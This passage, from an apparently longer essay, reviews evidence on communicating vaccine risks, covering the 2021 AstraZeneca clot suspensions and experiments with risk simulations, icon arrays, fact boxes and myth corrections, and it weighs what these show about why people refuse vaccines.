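Suspensions also alerted doctors and gave officials time to find out who was at risk, benefits that this sum leaves out. British experts concluded in late March that the syndrome was hard to treat and needed unusual treatment, so it was important for doctors to recognise it. Of the 79 patients reported by 31 March, 24% had died, compared with 17% of the 366 reported later. Earlier diagnosis and better treatment could explain the improvement, but doctors may simply have begun to report milder cases. Britain achieved some of the same alertness without a full suspension, so the figures don't show whether suspensions were necessary.

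In the uptake study, the researchers concluded that regulators should be cautious about departing from their usual safety procedures just to protect public confidence. The American team that surveyed people around the Johnson & Johnson pause likewise thought the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination. They found that its effect on unvaccinated people's behaviour was mixed and depended on how much they trusted the health authorities. People who trust officials may see a pause as proof that the safety system works, while others may see it as an admission of danger. These reactions could offset each other and leave an average effect close to zero.

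Britain's approach raised a different problem of trust. By 1 April the JCVI believed there was enough evidence of a danger to younger people and wanted the public to know as soon as possible, but the four-day Easter holiday was about to begin and no patient leaflets were ready. Lim wrote to the health secretary to urge timely action. The reply on 2 April was that people should know the risks, but that a rushed message could cause confusion. The coordinated announcement came on 7 April.

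Lim still thinks waiting was better than releasing the information piecemeal. That may be true of public confidence as a whole, and the regulator was publishing case counts in the meantime. But people under 40 who were vaccinated that weekend decided without the committee's assessment, and the delay came from the same wish to avoid alarm that sceptics accuse officials of. A warning a few days earlier might have reduced uptake somewhat among older people, for whom the vaccine was clearly worthwhile, but the delay gave younger people a real grievance.

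The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that British systems had "responded effectively to vaccine safety issues" but could still improve, especially in their use of electronic health records, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. Better use of these records would address the most important weakness in March 2021, when the regulator depended on doctors to notice a syndrome that few of them had heard of.

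## Simulations, fact boxes and corrections: does showing the risks differently change the judgement?

British officials in 2021 worried about when to publish the risk of clots and how to word it. Presenting the same figures more clearly should change some minds if people refuse vaccines because they misweigh small risks, but few if they distrust the figures or have already decided. Trials of leaflets, simulations and corrections therefore also test why people refuse, although most record only what people say they would do.

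### Rare events on paper and in experience

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between two gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money. The table shows four of the six problems.

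| Option | Alternative | Chose the option after reading the odds | Chose the option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 points for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |

People who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, as prospect theory predicts, while people who sampled outcomes chose as if the rare ones were less likely than they were. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. The choice in the first row resembles vaccination, because people can accept a small certain loss to avoid a rare large one. Most people who read the odds accepted the small loss, while most who sampled risked the large one.

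One reason is that people sampled very little, with a median of 15 clicks per problem. In the second row, 18 of the 25 samplers never saw the 32 points. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that such unlucky samples explain the gap without any special psychology of experience. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, reply that sampling error does not fully explain why people give rare events too little weight.

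Hertwig and colleagues use a vaccine as their opening example. Parents could read on an official website that the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough leads to seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Their doctor has the same figure, but also remembers many vaccinated children who were fine. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure. If the harm affected one child in a million, a doctor would need to vaccinate almost 700,000 children to have an even chance of seeing even one case.

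Most parents learn about a vaccine's serious side effects only from leaflets, news reports and other people's stories, so they are likely to give them too much weight. They know measles mainly from their own lives, in which it has hardly ever appeared, so they are likely to give it too little weight, and both errors make refusal more likely. If so, parents who read the rates for both would exaggerate both, and hesitancy should fall when there is an outbreak nearby. A parent whose older child had the same injection without trouble could also be reassured by that small sample of experience, which nobody has for a new vaccine.

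### A simulation for undecided Germans

Wegwarth, Mansmann and colleagues (2023), in *Vaccination Intention Following Receipt of Vaccine Information Through Interactive Simulation vs Text*, tested whether simulated experience helps. In April and May 2022, during the Omicron wave, they recruited 1,255 German adults who had not had a Covid-19 vaccine. They excluded people who had made a definite decision, so all participants said they would "probably" or "probably not" have one, or were unsure.

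All participants received the same figures for infections, hospital stays, intensive-care admissions and deaths among 100,000 vaccinated and 100,000 unvaccinated people exposed to the virus, for four age groups. They were also given information on the vaccine's possible harms, such as heart muscle inflammation in men up to 35. One group read this as text, and the other explored it in an interactive simulation that showed cases one after another, as people come across events in life. Before and afterwards, participants said on five-point scales whether they would get vaccinated and whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

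| Change after the information | Simulation (604 people) | Text (651 people) |
|---|---|---|
| More willing to be vaccinated | 19.5% | 15.3% |
| Less willing | 9.7% | 10.8% |
| Judged benefits against harms more favourably | 32.6% | 18.0% |
| Judged them less favourably | 7.3% | 11.0% |

About seven in ten people in each group did not change their intention to get vaccinated. For every 24 people, the simulation moved one more person up the intention scale than the text did, and that move could be as small as from "probably not" to "unsure". The simulation's effect on how people judged the benefits and harms was more than three times as large. People can evidently learn that a vaccine does more good than harm and still not want it, which is hard to explain if misjudging the risks was their only reason for hesitating.

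The size of the effect is uncertain because the two groups differed at the start. In the simulation group, 55% thought that the harms outweighed the benefits, compared with 48% of those who read the text. The simulation group was also less educated and less satisfied with the government's handling of the pandemic. Wegwarth and colleagues adjusted for these differences and suggest that their results may understate what simulations can do. That is plausible for intentions, since dissatisfied people changed theirs less. For the judgement of benefits and harms, though, the simulation group started with a less favourable view and so had more room to improve. Without the adjustments, the difference between 19.5% and 15.3% is on the edge of statistical significance.

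German law had required the 108 health workers in the sample to be vaccinated since March. They were more likely than the others to improve their judgement of the vaccine, but their odds of becoming more willing to have it were only about half as high. Wegwarth and colleagues conclude that the law should probably not compel people whom information campaigns have failed to convince. This result is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because health workers who were still unvaccinated in April had already resisted pressure from their employers and were probably more determined than the rest of the sample.

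The trial also left out people who had definitely decided against vaccination, the group that matters most to the explanation. They most resemble the opponents in Fuławka and colleagues' study, who seemed to disregard probabilities even after opening the boxes. A better way of showing probabilities may therefore not influence them.

### A million dots

An icon array is a picture with one symbol for each person, coloured differently for those who suffer some harm. It shows the denominator, which people tend to neglect when they read "six cases". Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022), in *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects*, tested an icon array two days after American officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Some of their 1,052 participants only read about the pause, and others also scrolled through a million dots, one of which was red.

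Participants then rated how much the news had increased their hesitancy, their worry about safety and their reluctance to recommend the vaccine. On a scale from 0 (no increase) to 1 (a large increase), the average was 0.66 without the dots and 0.53 with them. In a second experiment with 851 people, the averages were 0.63 and 0.52. It made little difference whether the text gave the risk as a number of cases, a ratio or a percentage. There was some sign that the dots also reduced the damage to opinions of other Covid-19 vaccines.

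In the second experiment, some people saw an array with the red dot and 10,000 green dots for the lives the vaccine would save. This was ten times too many by the researchers' own assumptions, which were that 1 in 10 unvaccinated people would catch Covid-19 and 1 in 100 of those would die, or 1,000 deaths per million people. Even with the exaggerated benefit, this array worked no better than the single red dot. Fansher and colleagues suggest that scrolling may have taught people how large a million is. If so, participants had overestimated the vaccine's risk because the number meant little to them, and they did not weigh that risk against the disease.

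The red dot was also soon out of date, because the official rate rose about fourfold. Four red dots in a million would probably have been about as reassuring, but a picture makes an early estimate look more settled than it is.

Showing both risks side by side did help in another American experiment. *An effective COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy intervention focused on the relative risks* describes the Relative Risk Tool, which compares the risks of vaccination with those of infection. In May 2022, 400 people saw information either from the tool or from the CDC. The tool changed risk perceptions and raised intention to be vaccinated more than the CDC information did, even though it accurately reported serious adverse outcomes. A second survey of 615 people that November found changes in the same direction, but it had no comparison group because everyone used the tool.

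*Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* reports that stories about individual patients still sway people who have seen the numbers pictured in an icon array.

### Fact boxes

A fact box is a small table comparing outcomes, both good and bad, for equal numbers of people with and without a treatment. Felgendreff, Renkewitz and Betsch (2023), in *How Communicating Vaccine Benefits and Harms in Fact Boxes Affects Risk Perceptions*, wrote fact boxes for a vaccine against dysomeria, the invented disease from the message-board experiments. In the boxes, 48% of unvaccinated people exposed to the virus would fall ill. Depending on the version, vaccination reduced this to 38.4%, 9.1% or zero. Either 16.8% or 33.6% of people had fever after vaccination, compared with 4% after a dummy injection.

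The analysis of the first experiment included 430 Americans who understood the box well enough. Those who read about a more effective vaccine were more willing to have it and thought it less risky, although its side effects were the same. Effectiveness accounted for about 8% of the variation in perceived risk, while doubling the side effects accounted for about 1%. The second experiment, with 541 people, had similar results. Leaving the benefits out of the box made people less willing to have the vaccine than telling them it worked perfectly.

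Felgendreff, Renkewitz and Betsch attribute the lower perceived risk to the affect heuristic, a tendency to judge benefits and risks from one overall feeling about something. A simpler explanation is that people asked how risky "the vaccination" is may count the risk of catching the disease anyway, which is higher with a vaccine that leaves 38% of exposed people infected.

People's willingness to have this vaccine is itself questionable. The scenario stated that dysomeria affects 1 person in 100,000 a year. Vaccinating 100,000 people would therefore prevent less than one infection a year and cause about 12,800 extra fevers, even with the lower rate of side effects. The fact box gave the chance of illness among people *exposed* to the virus, as real ones often do, so it left out most of *q*, the chance of infection. Felgendreff, Renkewitz and Betsch acknowledge that participants may have overlooked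 the words "exposed to". A reader who did would think the benefit was thousands of times larger than it was. The same format was much less misleading for Germans in the spring of 2022, when hardly anyone could expect to avoid the coronavirus.

Very rare harms are also hard to show in fact boxes. The second experiment used groups of 100 people, and the researchers had to raise the rates of the disease's complications so that no entry would be zero. In a box based on 1,000 people, a harm of one in a million appears as zero or needs a separate line.

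The main results exclude the quarter to a third of participants who failed a comprehension test. These participants rated both vaccination and going without it as riskier than the others did. With everyone included, the side-effect rate no longer had a significant effect on perceived risk in the first experiment or on intentions in the second. The vaccine's effectiveness still had an influence. Even in a careful table, the side-effect figures made only a small difference, which was hard to detect unless the analysis left out people who had misread the table.

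In *Aufklärung durch behördliche Impfkommunikation*, Rebitschek, Jenny and colleagues (2025) tested real fact boxes on Covid-19 vaccines in May 2021 and analysed responses from about 2,300 German adults. Participants saw a fact box as a table, a fact box as a graphic, a government advertisement, a text about the freedoms planned for vaccinated people, or a text that described going unvaccinated as irresponsible. They had to stay on the page for at least 60 seconds.

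People who saw either fact box knew most about the vaccine afterwards. The graphic fact box and the moral text raised the intention to be vaccinated, and the other three did not. With the graphic box, 12% of undecided people and 8% of sceptics, meaning those who would "probably not" have the vaccine, moved towards acceptance. The groups were small, so this amounts to six or seven people. The trial does not show that graphics work better than tables, because the researchers compared each group's answers before and after, and the table came close to the threshold that the graphic passed.

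Trust in the vaccines rose slightly in all five groups, whatever they had seen, which may be because people answered the same question twice. Wegwarth and colleagues' trial had no group that received no information, so the same effect may explain some of the improvement among its text readers.

### Denials, corrections and images that misfired

Some messages have made people more worried. In experiments summarised by the BPS Research Digest (2012), Cornelia Betsch and Katharina Sachse asked 115 people to imagine that a paediatrician had recommended a vaccine for their eight-month-old. They read warnings from the internet, such as that multiple vaccines overwhelm a baby's immune system, followed by a reply. Half read that there was "no evidence" for such claims and half that there was "only sporadic evidence". Those who read "no evidence" thought the vaccine riskier and were less willing to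 accept it, especially if they favoured complementary medicine.

In a second experiment, with 119 people, the absolute denial had this effect when it came from a drug company but not when it came from a government health department. This difference makes the reaction look fairly sensible, because a company that admits a weak point in its case gives people some reason to believe the rest, while one that admits nothing may be hiding something. Both groups read a denial, so the experiments show that a strong denial can be worse than a moderate one, but not that it is worse than saying nothing.

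In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) tested four messages about MMR on 1,759 American parents. One corrected the claim that the vaccine causes autism, and another described the dangers of measles, mumps and rubella. A third showed pictures of sick children, and the fourth told a mother's story of her baby's hospital stay with measles. The texts came almost word for word from CDC material. A comparison group read about feeding birds.

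No message made parents more willing to give MMR to a future child. The correction reduced belief that some vaccines cause autism, but among the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, an estimated 45% were "very likely" to vaccinate after the correction, compared with 70% in the comparison group. The pictures increased belief in the link with autism. Among the same least favourable parents, the story about the harm of measles raised the share who thought serious side effects from MMR were very likely, from 7.7% to 13.8%.

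Nyhan and colleagues suggest that once the correction had removed one worry, parents defended their reluctance by thinking of others. The effects of the story and the pictures fit Sunstein's suspicion that almost any talk of danger makes people think about the worst case. A parent who has just imagined a baby in hospital may carry that fear over to the next question, which is about the vaccine.

Some caution is needed because the least favourable third included only about 120 parents for each message. Their average attitude was at the midpoint of the scale, so they were more lukewarm about vaccines than opposed to them. The most favourable parents had little room to become more willing. Their response differed from that of the least favourable parents, but the margin of error around the difference was very large.

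### Later tests of backfire

Repeating a myth to deny it might backfire by making the myth more familiar and therefore more believable. In *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson repeated a 2017 study that had reported this effect and a similar one from frightening images. They tested people straight after the corrections and again a week later. Setting myths beside facts reduced misconceptions, and they found no condition that increased misconceptions at either point.

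Nyhan and colleagues reported that intentions to vaccinate fell even though their correction improved beliefs. Nyhan and Reifler found a fall in intentions again for the flu vaccine in 2015, but other teams have found no effect on intentions or a positive effect on attitudes. Clayton, Flynn and colleagues, including Nyhan, tested for the effect using vaccination records in *Evaluating the Effects of Vaccine Messaging on Immunization Intentions and Behavior*. In Vermont, 678 parents with at least slight doubts about vaccines read either a health department letter that refuted common myths, a letter about how many parents vaccinate, a standard letter or no letter.

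No letter changed attitudes, beliefs or intentions, and none changed how many children were up to date six months later. With the letter about myths, the share of children who were up to date was an estimated 1.7 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from about 4 points lower to 7 points higher. The letter is therefore unlikely to have backfired badly across the whole group. But most of these parents had mild doubts, and fewer than a quarter had ever delayed a vaccine, so the study provides little evidence about parents who are firmly opposed. In a second study, parents of 618 children who were overdue for vaccines received the letters by post, and the letter about myths again did no better than the standard one.

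In *Different vaccination debunking interventions*, Morgan, Kornides and colleagues (2025) assigned 892 American adults who were concerned about vaccine safety to read nothing, a fact alone, a myth followed by a fact, or a fact before and after a myth. Penn Medicine, the hospital system of the researchers' university, reports that no format reduced the intention to have a Covid-19 booster. Putting the myth before the fact, which some experts had advised against, strengthened that intention. CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine myth-busting can work, study suggests* reports that the increase came from people who had already completed their first course of vaccination.

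Corrections may work better when they explain why a claim is false. *Using a mental model approach to undercut the effects of exposure* (Jamieson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) addressed the fear that DNA left over from making mRNA vaccines could enter people's own DNA and cause cancer. In two randomised trials, the explanation weakened the effect of exposure to this idea. Someone who understands how a process works can check a claim with less need to trust whoever denies it.

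Corrections therefore seem to backfire only occasionally, for some people and some messages, so health agencies need not avoid them. More often, corrections have little effect. Clayton and colleagues could rule out even modest improvements on most of their measures, and they estimate that detecting the small effects that remain possible would take thousands of participants.

### Informing and persuading

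Nearly all these trials count a rise in willingness to be vaccinated as a success. That measure suits advertising, but information should help people make decisions that fit the evidence and their own priorities, and sometimes that means refusal. A healthy 25-year-old who learned the true risks of the AstraZeneca vaccine in spring 2021, and who could soon have a different one, had good reason to become less willing.

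The simulation used by Wegwarth and colleagues made one in ten people less willing to be vaccinated. Some of them may have learned something relevant from it, such as a young man who had never heard of heart muscle inflammation after vaccination. Others may have reacted to the word "inflammation" and ignored its frequency. The researchers did not ask people why they had changed their minds, so nobody can tell the two groups apart.

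Fact boxes for medicines are meant to inform people without steering them towards a particular choice. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reports that, in randomised trials, people who received the Drug Facts Box understood a drug better and made better-informed choices. The box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, shows that two large trials taken together found no meaningful benefit and gives the rate of brain swelling or bleeding, which should put many patients off. A comparable test for vaccines would vary the real balance of risks, by age or infection rate, and check whether people accept the vaccine more often when the balance favours vaccination and less often when it does not. Felgendreff, Renkewitz and Betsch came closest to this, and their readers responded clearly to the benefits but only weakly to the harms.

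Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks sometimes reduces vaccination, as officials may fear. Wegwarth and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues, with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, in which disclosing a vaccine's negative features reduced acceptance but increased trust in the health authorities and limited conspiracy beliefs. An agency that will need the public's trust for the next vaccine therefore has a reason to tolerate lower acceptance now. Rebitschek and colleagues found no such drop in acceptance from their fact boxes in 2021. They argue that informed choice, which German law requires in medical care, is compatible with high vaccination rates as long as the vaccine's benefits are large enough.

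That condition fails when a disease is so rare that the vaccine mostly protects other people. A complete and accurate fact box for a parent in a town without measles might favour refusal, and a health agency would then need another argument for vaccination. Rebitschek and colleagues' moral text raised intentions to vaccinate among people already inclined to accept and among undecided people who did not want more information. They warn that such messages raise ethical questions and can have unintended effects. Their text, adapted from newspaper commentary, pressed a judgement on readers. An agency could instead state how many infections in other people one vaccination prevents and leave parents to decide how much that matters to them.
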